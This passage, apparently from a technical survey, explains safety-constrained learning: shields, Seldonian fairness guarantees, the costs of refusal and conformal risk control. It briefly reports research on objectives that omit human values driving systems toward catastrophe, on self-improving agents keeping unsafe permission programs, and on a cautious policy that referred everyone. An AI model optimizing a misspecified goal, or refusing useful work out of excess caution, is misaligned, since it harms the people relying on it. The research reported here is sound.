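The method also needs a backup controller and a region where that controller provably works. For a hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's own equations, so the method still relied on a model. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright, but the safe region was so small that the shield overrode every action the learned policy chose.

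In *RECREG* (2026), the same two researchers have the algorithm learn the backup policy as well. The user writes the rule and chooses ε, the largest acceptable probability of breaking it. If the exact probabilities of the environment are known, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the algorithm has to estimate them, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state about

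(H / ε′)² × |S| × ln(|A||S| / δ)

times, leaving out a constant factor. H is the number of steps within which an unsafe action shows its effect, ε′ is slightly less than the risk allowed per step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With H = 10, 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 9 trillion tries of each action in each state. Those tries include the dangerous actions that the shield is meant to prevent.

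As with SPIBB, the experiments went much better than the bound suggests. The algorithm reached the chosen level of safety in almost all the small test environments, with or without a model, and fell short mainly in the larger ones. For tasks with image input, such as the submarine game Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used neural networks, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the learned model is. In Seaquest, violations were rare and scores were higher than with the competing methods.

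### Chances per step and chances per training run

A small risk at each step becomes a large one over time. If a machine has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the others, the chance that it fails at least once in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To keep the total risk over those steps at 5%, the designer can allow at most 0.005% per step. The shield tested on the hopping robot divides its risk this way. It allowed 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps, which guaranteed only that 90% of episodes would be safe, although all the tested episodes were.

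Equal shares are often too cautious, because many steps carry almost no risk. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each step and carrying the rest forward. If the machine runs forever, the shares must shrink so that their sum stays within ε. One of their schedules allots 61% of ε to the first step and 0.006% to the hundredth, so the shield becomes stricter over time.

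In the Seldonian guarantee of Thomas and colleagues, δ bounds the probability that a training run returns an unacceptable policy, so it does not grow with use of the policy. But an acceptable policy can still cause harm. If g limits crashes to 1 in 1,000 trips, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips with an acceptable policy may have about 100 crashes.

The guarantee for the hopping robot's shield is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model is accurate enough to keep the chance of leaving the safe set during a run to at most ε. In the Seldonian framework, the limit ε would be part of the constraint function g.

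### Which harms fit the form

The user of a shield writes the rule, but it has to describe something that must not happen during a run. Such rules can do more than forbid certain positions. In one Seaquest experiment, the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. No single position breaks this rule, so the researchers described it with a separate counter, in which running out of time is the state to avoid.

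If the user of a Seldonian algorithm labels the recorded trips that ended in a crash, the algorithm can limit how often crashes happen, but it would not intervene to prevent an individual crash. It would also need a great deal of data if crashes were rare. A shield needs no records of crashes, provided its model is right.

Other harms do not fit this form. If a model underrates one group of job applicants and overrates another, the unfairness appears only in the average over many predictions. Low blood sugar is a harder case. The international consensus tolerates a little of it, so a rule that forbids any low reading would be stricter than doctors ask. A counter could cap the time spent low each day, but the shield would also need a model of how far a patient's blood sugar might fall after each dose. If that model allowed for every skipped meal and unplanned run, the shield might not permit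 any useful dose.

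## Can users say what they mean by safe, and should they?

Unfair hiring and low blood sugar do not fit the form of a forbidden state, so someone has to define them another way. A Seldonian algorithm leaves the definition to the user, and its guarantee covers whatever constraint g the user writes, even a badly chosen one. Fairness is a good test of whether people can define safety constraints well, because it has many competing definitions. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use.

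### Five definitions of fairness

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A, where 60 applicants would repay, and 100 from group B, where 30 would. One classifier approves exactly the people who would repay. A second approves 45 people in each group, so it turns away 15 good borrowers in A and accepts 15 people in B who would default. The table applies the five definitions of fairness that Thomas and colleagues used to test their classification algorithm.

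| Definition | What it requires of the bank | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | One group's approval rate is at least 80% of the other's | Fails (50%) | Passes (100%) |
| Demographic parity | Both groups have the same approval rate | Fails (60% and 30%) | Passes (45% and 45%) |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who would repay, both groups have the same approval rate | Passes (100% and 100%) | Fails (75% and 100%) |
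| Predictive equality | Among people who would default, both groups have the same approval rate | Passes (0% and 0%) | Fails (0% and 21%) |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold | Passes | Fails |

The first classifier makes no mistakes but fails two of the definitions. An algorithm built to enforce demographic parity would lead the bank to choose the second classifier, even if the bank and its customers cared only about treating good borrowers alike.

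Many fairness algorithms settle this choice in advance. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites methods by Calders and colleagues (2009) and Zafar and colleagues (2017) for demographic parity and related measures. The software package Fairlearn is more flexible. It uses a method by Agarwal and colleagues, which *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes as turning the task into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some errors count more than others. The result is the classifier with the fewest training errors under a prescribed constraint. The user can choose only a constraint that the method supports, and gets no guarantee about new data. When Thomas and colleagues tested Fairlearn and Zafar and colleagues' Fairness Constraints, each behaved unfairly under at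 least one of the five definitions. The interface by Thomas and colleagues accepts all five, because a user can write each one as an expression using a few rates.

### Demands that no model can meet

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

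Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable. For any program that sorts people into high and low risk,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the program never rates a non-reoffender high risk or never rates a reoffender high risk.

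In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and that in both groups the program rates 70% of reoffenders as high-risk and 60% of its high-risk ratings are right.

| | Group with p = 51% | Group with p = 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 357 | 273 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 595 | 455 |
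| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 238 of 490 (49%) | 182 of 610 (30%) |

Lowering the 49% to 30% without changing the PPV would mean catching only 43% of reoffenders in the first group. The program could instead catch 70% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups. A high-risk rating would then be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They ask first that the scores be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also ask that reoffenders have the same average score x in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of reoffenders,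 so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

This can hold for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the program predicts perfectly. Otherwise the groups must have the same value of p. Kleinberg and colleagues show that data can approximately meet the conditions only if they come close to one of these two cases. The theorem also applies to human judges, and it does not determine which condition to give up.

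A user of a Seldonian algorithm can easily set limits that no model can meet. Suppose the bank wants demographic parity and equalized odds, each to within 5 percentage points, and an accuracy of at least 75%. With the two groups of applicants above, even a classifier given the true repayment outcomes could not meet all these limits, because the first two cap accuracy at 69%. Weber and colleagues explain that an algorithm should return No Solution Found in such cases. It may still return a model by mistake, but only with the small probability that the user's choices of δ allow.

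Refusing is better than returning a compromise without showing which demand was not met, as a soft constraint does. But the bank would also get a refusal if its limits were compatible and it had too few records. Unless someone recognizes that the limits conflict, the bank could spend years collecting data that cannot help.

### When a fair decision does harm later

All five definitions compare decisions but don't cover what happens to people afterward. Liu and colleagues studied those consequences in a lending model where repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

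Suppose a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, while the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The bank profits only from people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Borrowers gain points on average if their chance is above 67%. In group A, 60% of people have a 90% chance of repaying. Group B is a small minority, in which 20% have a 90% chance, 40% have a 50% chance, and the rest have a chance below 50%.

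Without a fairness limit, the bank lends to 20% of group B. These borrowers gain an average of 52.5 points, which raises the whole group's average score by 10.5. Under demographic parity, the bank's cheapest way to comply is to lend to 60% of group B as well. The additional borrowers lose an average of 37.5 points, so the group's average score falls by 4.5 instead of rising.

Liu and colleagues proved that requiring either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can leave a group better off, unchanged or worse off, depending on the population. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may pass over people who would have gained from a loan. The fairness requirements lower a group's average score in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay.

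The example depends on knowing how each decision changes a score. Weber and colleagues designed ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), their algorithm for delayed effects, for users who do not know this but have records of what happened. The user chooses a group, a later outcome I, such as savings after two years, and a minimum τ for its average. The constraint function is

g(θ) = τ − average of I in the group under classifier θ

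For each person, the records must contain the features, the correct label, the group, the old classifier's prediction with its probability, and the later outcome. The guarantee assumes that a given prediction has the same later effect whichever classifier makes it, and that the world has not changed since the bank collected the records. The second assumption is hard to rely on here because the bank has to wait two years to observe each outcome.

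In the foster care experiment, the classifier used five features to predict whether a young person would have a full-time job. One limit protected White youth and another protected Black youth, each with δ = 10%. Over 500 trials, Weber and colleagues compared ELF with ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm that enforced definitions like the five above. ELF never broke either limit. All the alternatives broke the limit for Black youth every time they returned a classifier, and some always broke both. ELF's classifiers were 83% accurate with 1,000 records, compared with over 90% for the alternatives, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

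In the simulated later outcome, the classifier's prediction had a weight of 0.9 and random variation a weight of 0.1. The other algorithms had no information about that outcome. The experiment therefore confirms that limiting current decisions does not necessarily protect later outcomes, but it does not measure how often such limits fail in real welfare or lending decisions. When Weber and colleagues gave the prediction less weight, ELF still returned no unfair classifiers, but it returned No Solution Found more often because the prediction's effect was harder to separate from noise.

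### Meeting the limit while the harm grows

A model can satisfy g by making outcomes worse. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and a hospital limits the gap to 5 percentage points. Improving detection in group B may require better data, but the program can meet the limit without better data by lowering detection in group A to 70%. This reduces g from 0.15 to −0.05. With 1,000 cancer patients in each group, the total number of missed cancers rises from 400 to 600.

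Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that methods for enforcing equality between groups tend to combine levelling down with real improvements for the worse-off group. Maximizing accuracy works against levelling down, but only weakly when the disease is rare. If 1% of people have cancer, missing another fifth of the cancers in group A lowers that group's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. To avoid levelling down, they propose setting a minimum rate for every group. With a Seldonian algorithm, the hospital could require at least 85% detection in both A and B by entering the constraint g = 0.85 − detection rate once for each group.

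Harm can also grow where g does not measure it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that if a system's objective omits some of what people value and the system settles into a final state, everything omitted is at its lowest possible level. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention is limited, so the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100.

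Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. None can fall below 0, and the system maximizes only the first two. The total peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. If the system continues, the first two rise to 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, leaving a total of 14.1, lower than at the start. A constraint that keeps diversity at 5 or more would protect it, but well-being would still fall to 0.

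*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which optimizing an imperfect measure first helps and then harms the real goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more extreme version, in which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A system with sufficiently limited capabilities can still do good with a much simpler reward function.

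The safety test measures only g, so it cannot catch either kind of mistake, and Thomas and colleagues do not claim that it protects against harms the user never considered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better, at least in theory, by regularly revising the objective as they see its effects. A user of a Seldonian algorithm could likewise add a constraint after each new harm appears, but by then someone has suffered it, and each new training run has its own risk of failure.

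### What people choose when researchers ask them

Luo and colleagues asked people without AI expertise to make the choices a Seldonian interface would require. In sessions of nearly two hours, each person decided which features of a credit-rating model to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each, and how much unfairness to accept. The analysis covers the 26 people who judged the fairness of the model's outcomes.

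None of the 26 people chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics that experts use most. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's rating to stay the same if only a feature such as age changes. It accounted for 31 of their 128 pairs of feature and metric. For another 28, they designed their own metric, usually by combining existing ones. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, so an algorithm with one built-in definition could not have given them what they asked for.

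Participants also set strict thresholds, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers. Luo and colleagues compare these with a legal benchmark of 20% and a common industry standard of 10%. The thresholds are the most unfairness participants would accept, and don't measure how much accuracy they would give up to reduce it. Nine participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, even with explanations, charts and a researcher in the room.

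People's judgments also depend on what they think caused a difference. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people about a hypothetical cancer prediction system. In one question, models trained separately on two races were 88% and 78% accurate. Participants rated three joint models, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% and 78%. When the separate models performed equally well, or when participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants tended to consider it fairer to keep the difference. But in this question, the model with 88% for both races is better for one race than the model that keeps the difference, and no worse for the other. Someone who wrote a preference for keeping the difference into g could rule out the most accurate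 model. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through university mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, so other people might answer differently.

Professionals are not always clearer about what they mean. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI software. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy, and one said of a Covid-19 model that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Another knew how to compare false positives between groups but also counted the F1-score, an ordinary measure of performance, as a main fairness metric. The participants' teams often gave deadlines and missing features priority over fairness.

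Together, these studies suggest that many people can express a considered view of fairness with enough help, but that a box for typing a formula is not enough. None tested whether people's choices would have prevented the harms they had in mind.

### Who should set the limit

The case for user choice is most convincing when the user shares the interests of the person at risk, as a doctor usually does with a patient. A bank or an employer writes g for harms that fall on other people, and could choose a g that serves its own interests. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on a US health survey to predict patients' use of medical care and compared its treatment of Black and white people by 12 metrics. Eight indicated bias against Black people and four against white people, so a company could support either conclusion by choosing which metric to report.

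A Seldonian guarantee could make such a choice look more respectable, since the company could truthfully claim 95% confidence that its model meets the limit. Weber and colleagues warn in a footnote that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias. Meding and Hagendorff recommend justifying the metric before analyzing the data and, in the longer run, registering the plan publicly. The user must specify g before a Seldonian algorithm runs, but a company could still try several definitions and publish only the one that suits it.

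A regulator could prevent this by fixing the definition for everyone, which would also make companies' results comparable. But a regulator has to choose among the same incompatible definitions. The legal benchmark that Luo and colleagues cite requires one group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other's. If the bank in the first example had to follow this rule and also wanted equalized odds, its approval rate for people who will default would have to be at least 47% of its approval rate for people who will repay. Equal approval rates can also hurt the group that the rule is meant to protect, as the credit score example shows. Liu and colleagues suggest that rules could target later outcomes directly, but such rules would depend on accurate predictions of those outcomes.

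Fixing a minimum and letting users add their own constraints avoids much of this difficulty. The minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose could serve as the fixed minimum, and a Seldonian algorithm can already combine constraints from different sources. For example, a regulator might require a cancer screening program to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group, with δ = 1%. A hospital could then add its own limit on false alarms or on the gap between groups. Each added constraint can only rule out more models, so the hospital cannot weaken the minimum.

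This works best if the required minimum restricts harm within each group. In the lending example, a rule that the bank must approve at least 80% of good borrowers in each group would allow the classifier that makes no mistakes, while the 80% rule for approval rates would forbid it. A hospital that adds too many limits of its own may get No Solution Found and keep using an older program that misses more cancers. The regulator would also have to hold the test data itself or restrict the number of attempts, since repeated testing on the same data would invalidate the guarantee.

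## What the guarantee costs in data, accuracy and refusals

A limit on harm can lower accuracy even with unlimited data, because the most accurate model may exceed the limit. In the résumé example, the best line overall has an average squared error of 0.67, while the best line that keeps the gap within 0.1 has an error of 0.91. Any method that enforces the limit loses this accuracy. The guarantee also requires more data, because the algorithm must show that its candidate is acceptable.

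Thomas and colleagues measured how much data the guarantee requires on the résumé problem, with δ at 5% and 200 simulated data sets of each size. Their quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed records of about 10,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000, and none of the lines it returned broke the limit. The employer in the example has only 1,000 records, so either version would usually refuse.

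### Predicting university grades

The algorithm did better on the records of the 43,303 Brazilian students, where it used nine entrance exam scores to predict grades in the first three semesters on a scale from 0 to 4. Thomas and colleagues limited the gap in average prediction error between women and men to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 5%. A negative gap in the table means the predictions underrate women relative to men.

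| Method | Gap in grade points |
|---|---|
| Least squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Soft constraint, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm always returned a solution, and its squared error was only slightly higher than that of the standard methods. The soft constraint with λ = 1 also met the limit on average, but Thomas and colleagues concluded from its error bars that it would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

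This experiment shows that 43,000 records are enough for this limit, but it gives little evidence of how often the algorithm fails. The researchers predicted each student's grades with a model trained on all the other students, so any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by a single student. Success on all of them is therefore not much more informative than success on one.

In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues measured how often classifiers failed when predicting whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0. They tested each of the five fairness definitions with δ = 5%. For each amount of training data, they drew 250 random training sets and checked the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students. They compared Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers with standard methods and with Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

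Both kinds of Seldonian algorithm stayed below the 5% failure rate for every definition. The standard methods usually returned unfair classifiers, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each failed under some definitions, but the comparison was partly uneven. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact. The Fairlearn code enforced demographic parity and equalized odds, so the researchers used equalized odds as a stand-in for the other three definitions. However, both methods often returned unfair classifiers from small data sets even under the definitions they were built for, which is stronger evidence against them.

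With small data sets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier, which was not counted as a failure in the failure rate. Some of the classifiers they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. However, the fairness limits were fairly loose. For demographic parity, the algorithm could accept a gap of up to 15 percentage points, and a tighter limit would have required more data.

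Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, tested RobinHood, the Seldonian algorithm for one-step decisions, on three problems. One was a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study and wrote several of their own fairness definitions. The others used German credit records and ProPublica's data on reoffending. On all three, RobinHood found fair policies that performed competitively with those of other algorithms. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, by contrast, warns of severe trade-offs between performance and fairness.

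### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

In the insulin experiment, the physician's range of calculator settings included some that were close to the best and others that caused frequent low blood sugar. The algorithm could keep the whole range or switch to one of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of it. With δ = 5% shared among 28 bounds, each bound could have at most about a 0.18% chance of failing.

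Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change with one month of data, and always did with about five months. It never increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. For comparison, they removed the constraint and had the same method pick the range with the highest estimated return. This version often increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, even though its return penalized low readings.

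The constraint caused little delay. The unconstrained method needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its choices were safe, and by then the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was frequently returning new policies. Most of that algorithm's refusals therefore came when there was too little data to choose a safe policy reliably, even without the constraint.

The definition of harm affected both how much data the algorithm needed and whether it returned a solution. When the researchers counted only time with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL as harm, the algorithm needed more data, probably because fewer readings carried any information about harm. When they instead required that time with high blood sugar not increase, it returned No Solution Found in every trial. They checked all 27 alternatives and found that each would have either increased that time or lowered the return, so more data would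 not have helped.

US regulators accept the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing, but the experiment left out much of what happens to a real patient, including exercise. The dosing formula also ignored insulin still active from earlier injections. The algorithm used a second simulated patient, similar to the first, to make its estimates less noisy. Without the second patient, the algorithm increased low blood sugar more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

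The comparison shows only what the constraint adds to one simple learning method, not whether the result would beat the adaptive insulin systems that already work well in clinics. Thomas and colleagues present all their algorithms as proofs of principle and say that neither insulin algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

### Why rare harms need so much data

A clean record does not prove that harm is impossible. If a model causes no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which such a record would have a 5% chance:

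(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. No failures in 200 insulin trials therefore implies a failure rate below about 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues also tested ten simulated adults with 32 trials each. Even with no failures in 32 trials, an adult's failure rate could be as high as 8.9%, so the experiment alone could not confirm the 5% limit for any one adult.

To show that a harm occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, a user needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. A model that meets the limit can still fail by chance during the first 30,000 cases. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of no failures.

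Only cases in which the harm could occur count toward these numbers. A hospital that wants to limit missed melanomas needs images of melanomas, however many images of harmless moles it has.

Li and Yu (2026) studied this problem in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, using three collections of medical images. They tested policies that turn a classifier's output into an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. A policy makes a serious error when its response to a severe case is too weak. The table shows how many severe cases Li and Yu had, and how many they would have needed to certify a limit on serious errors if no errors had occurred.

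| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Eye disease in diabetes | 65 | 180 | 918 |

Policies for chest X-rays and skin lesions were certified at 5%, but none were certified at 1%. The chosen chest X-ray policy made serious errors in 0.5% of severe test cases, while the upper bound from the calibration data was 4.69%.

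Greater caution also made the policies less useful. On the chest X-rays, adding Li and Yu's penalty for harm reduced serious errors from 4.68% to 0.54%, but it raised the average loss from the chosen actions, on a scale based on clinicians' preferences, from 0.39 to 1.18. Always taking the safest action would have given a loss of 2.94. When Li and Yu added an option to refer patients to a specialist and assigned it a low loss, the policy referred everyone.

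### More tests, smaller groups

A single test of a 1% limit needs 299 clean cases. The table lists 1,015 for skin lesions because Li and Yu compared many policies and tested each for several claims, so they had to divide a total failure probability of 5% among more than 1,300 tests. For chest X-rays, fixing one policy in advance would have lowered the requirement from 1,233 cases to 459, but Li and Yu had only 366.

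Small groups make this worse. The skin lesion data included 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, for testing harm. The policy made no serious errors on them, but the upper bound on its serious error rate was 21.6%, so the method refused to certify even a 5% limit. With only one statistical test, the bound would still have been 6.9%, and certifying a 5% limit would have required 59 cases with no serious errors.

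Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how much data an acceptable model needs to have a good chance of passing. They considered models that answer only when they seem reliable and leave other cases to someone else. Suppose at most 10% of a model's answers may be wrong, the true error rate is 5%, and the failure probability is 5%. With 179 answers, the test allows up to 11 errors, and the model stays within that number 81% of the time. If users want a separate guarantee for each of several groups, every group needs more data:

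| Groups | Answers needed per group for an 80% chance of passing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

As the number of groups grows, the data needed per group grows slowly, but the total grows quickly because each group needs its own data. The problem is harder for a Seldonian algorithm because it returns a model only if every constraint passes. If 50 groups each have an independent 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 1 in 70,000. For an 80% chance overall, each group would need a 99.6% chance.

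The distance between the true error rate and the limit affects the amount of data needed even more than the number of groups does. With 50 groups, each group needs 450 answers if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%. This is a problem for Seldonian algorithms, which tend to choose candidates close to the limit.

One remedy is to merge groups, although a merged group can hide a small group with many errors. Priye and colleagues searched for the groupings that certify the largest share of cases. In simulations with known error rates, the best grouping certified about 16 percentage points more than one that gave each group a similar amount of data. When they had to estimate the error rates, the gain fell to half a point. Proposing groupings with one set of data and choosing among them with another raised the gain to 6 points, but choosing groups of similar size at random did almost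 as well on average.

### What stays in place after a refusal

No Solution Found doesn't count as a failure of the algorithm, but it leaves the people affected with whatever is already in use. Suppose a hospital's current program misses 15% of fractures and a new candidate misses 8%. The limit is 10%, and the hospital tests the candidate on 500 fractures with the exact binomial bound. It will get No Solution Found about 60% of the time. If the hospital sees 2,000 fractures a year, the old program will miss about 140 more of them each year than the new one would.

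Setting the limit relative to the baseline avoids part of the problem, as long as the baseline is safe. In the insulin experiment, the patient's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 1% of the day under the physician's range, well within the international recommendation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that the fallback itself can be unsafe in AI agents that improve their own programs. The programs decided whether requests were authorized, and language models repeatedly rewrote them, often to make them more efficient. In each round, the system tested the current program and two proposed replacements. If all three failed, a common fallback rule kept the current program.

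Across 432 such rounds with complete testing, the rule left an unsafe program running 14 times, even though the tests had detected the fault. Returning to the original program, which was known to be correct, was safe every time. The 14 failures came from only three sequences of revisions, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the researchers also gave 42 faulty programs to each of two stronger language models to repair. All the options failed in 6 cases for one model and 8 for the other. In all 14 of these repair cases, keeping the current program was unsafe and returning to the original was safe.

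A program that passed earlier tests is not always a safe fallback. When Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules, systems that relied on old test scores kept unsafe programs in 22 of 48 histories, although a correct program was available in all 22. They recommend checking the fallback against current rules and pausing the system if no stored program passes. In their main experiment, returning to an earlier program that passed current checks still cut running costs by more than 43% on average.

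The hospital could likewise test its old program before relying on it. If the old program also fails, doctors could read the X-rays without it, provided there are enough doctors. When Li and Yu's method cannot certify a policy, it still reports the best one it found, labeled with the weaker evidence that supports it. This gives the hospital more information than No Solution Found, but someone has to decide whether to use an uncertified policy.

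### Other guarantees that users can set

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a guarantee of the Seldonian form by testing a list of settings for an existing model. Priye and colleagues use a version that tests settings in a fixed order, starting with a cautious one, and stops at the first failure. This version can return an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. It can therefore test each setting at the full δ, whereas Li and Yu divided δ among the settings. But one early failure ends the search, even if better settings come later.

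Conformal risk control, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, limits the average harm instead. It adjusts a single setting until

(total loss in n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the user's limit and B is the largest possible loss in one case. Adding B allows for the next case, which nobody has seen yet.

Suppose the fracture program flags an X-ray when its suspicion score exceeds a cutoff, and the hospital wants to miss at most 10% of fractures. With 500 fractures, conformal risk control allows up to 49 misses, since (49 + 1)/501 is just under 0.10. The exact binomial test with δ = 5% allows only 38. Conformal risk control therefore lets the hospital use a higher cutoff and raise fewer false alarms.

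If many hospitals set their cutoffs this way, the average true miss rate would be just under 10%, but nearly half would have a rate above 10%, and about 4% would have a rate above 12.5%. With a Seldonian guarantee at δ = 5%, at most 5% of hospitals would have a miss rate above 10%. The weaker guarantee, which limits only the average, needs less data. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 clean cases instead of 30,000.

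Li and Yu use almost the same formula for some of their uncertified policies, including the chest X-ray policy at the 1% limit. They treat the result only as a description, because it is not a valid bound for a policy picked as the best of many.

The original proof of conformal risk control requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. This holds for missed fractures, but not for every harm. Suppose a program keeps four medical claims, one of them false. A stricter cutoff might remove two true claims, which raises the false share from 25% to 50%. Prinster and colleagues extended the method to such cases. Their version checks settings from the safest onward and stops before the estimated harm exceeds the limit. In a test on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, it kept the share of false claims within the target. It also kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test,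 and often many more, partly because Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee.

### Moving part of the way from a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues' main method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy and an optimized one that may be unsafe. It limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe policy does. For each action, it takes the smaller of

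optimized probability and β × safe probability

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimized one.

In the following example, β = 2 caps the third treatment at 2 × 5% = 10%. The first two treatments keep their optimized probabilities of 20% and 30%. The three probabilities sum to 60%, so the method divides each by 0.6 to make them sum to 100%.

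| Treatment | Harm rate | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Blend with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 70% | 20% | 33% |
| Second | 5% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Third | 30% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Average harm | | 4.2% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

If the user tolerates 10% harm, β can rise to 3.1. In practice nobody knows the harm rates, so the method estimates them by importance sampling from records collected under earlier policies, the first of which was the safe one. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimated harm rate, plus an allowance for the next case, exceeds the tolerance. The cap also makes the estimate more stable. A record of the third treatment would have a weight of 10 under the optimized policy, but only 3.3 under the blend.

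To use the blend, a system can draw actions from the optimized policy and reject some of them. Here it would always accept the first two treatments, accept the third 20% of the time, and draw again after each rejection. This takes extra computation but no retraining, and the user can change the tolerance later.

The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one record were different. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The proof also assumes exact weights for the records, which are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues used approximations in their experiments.

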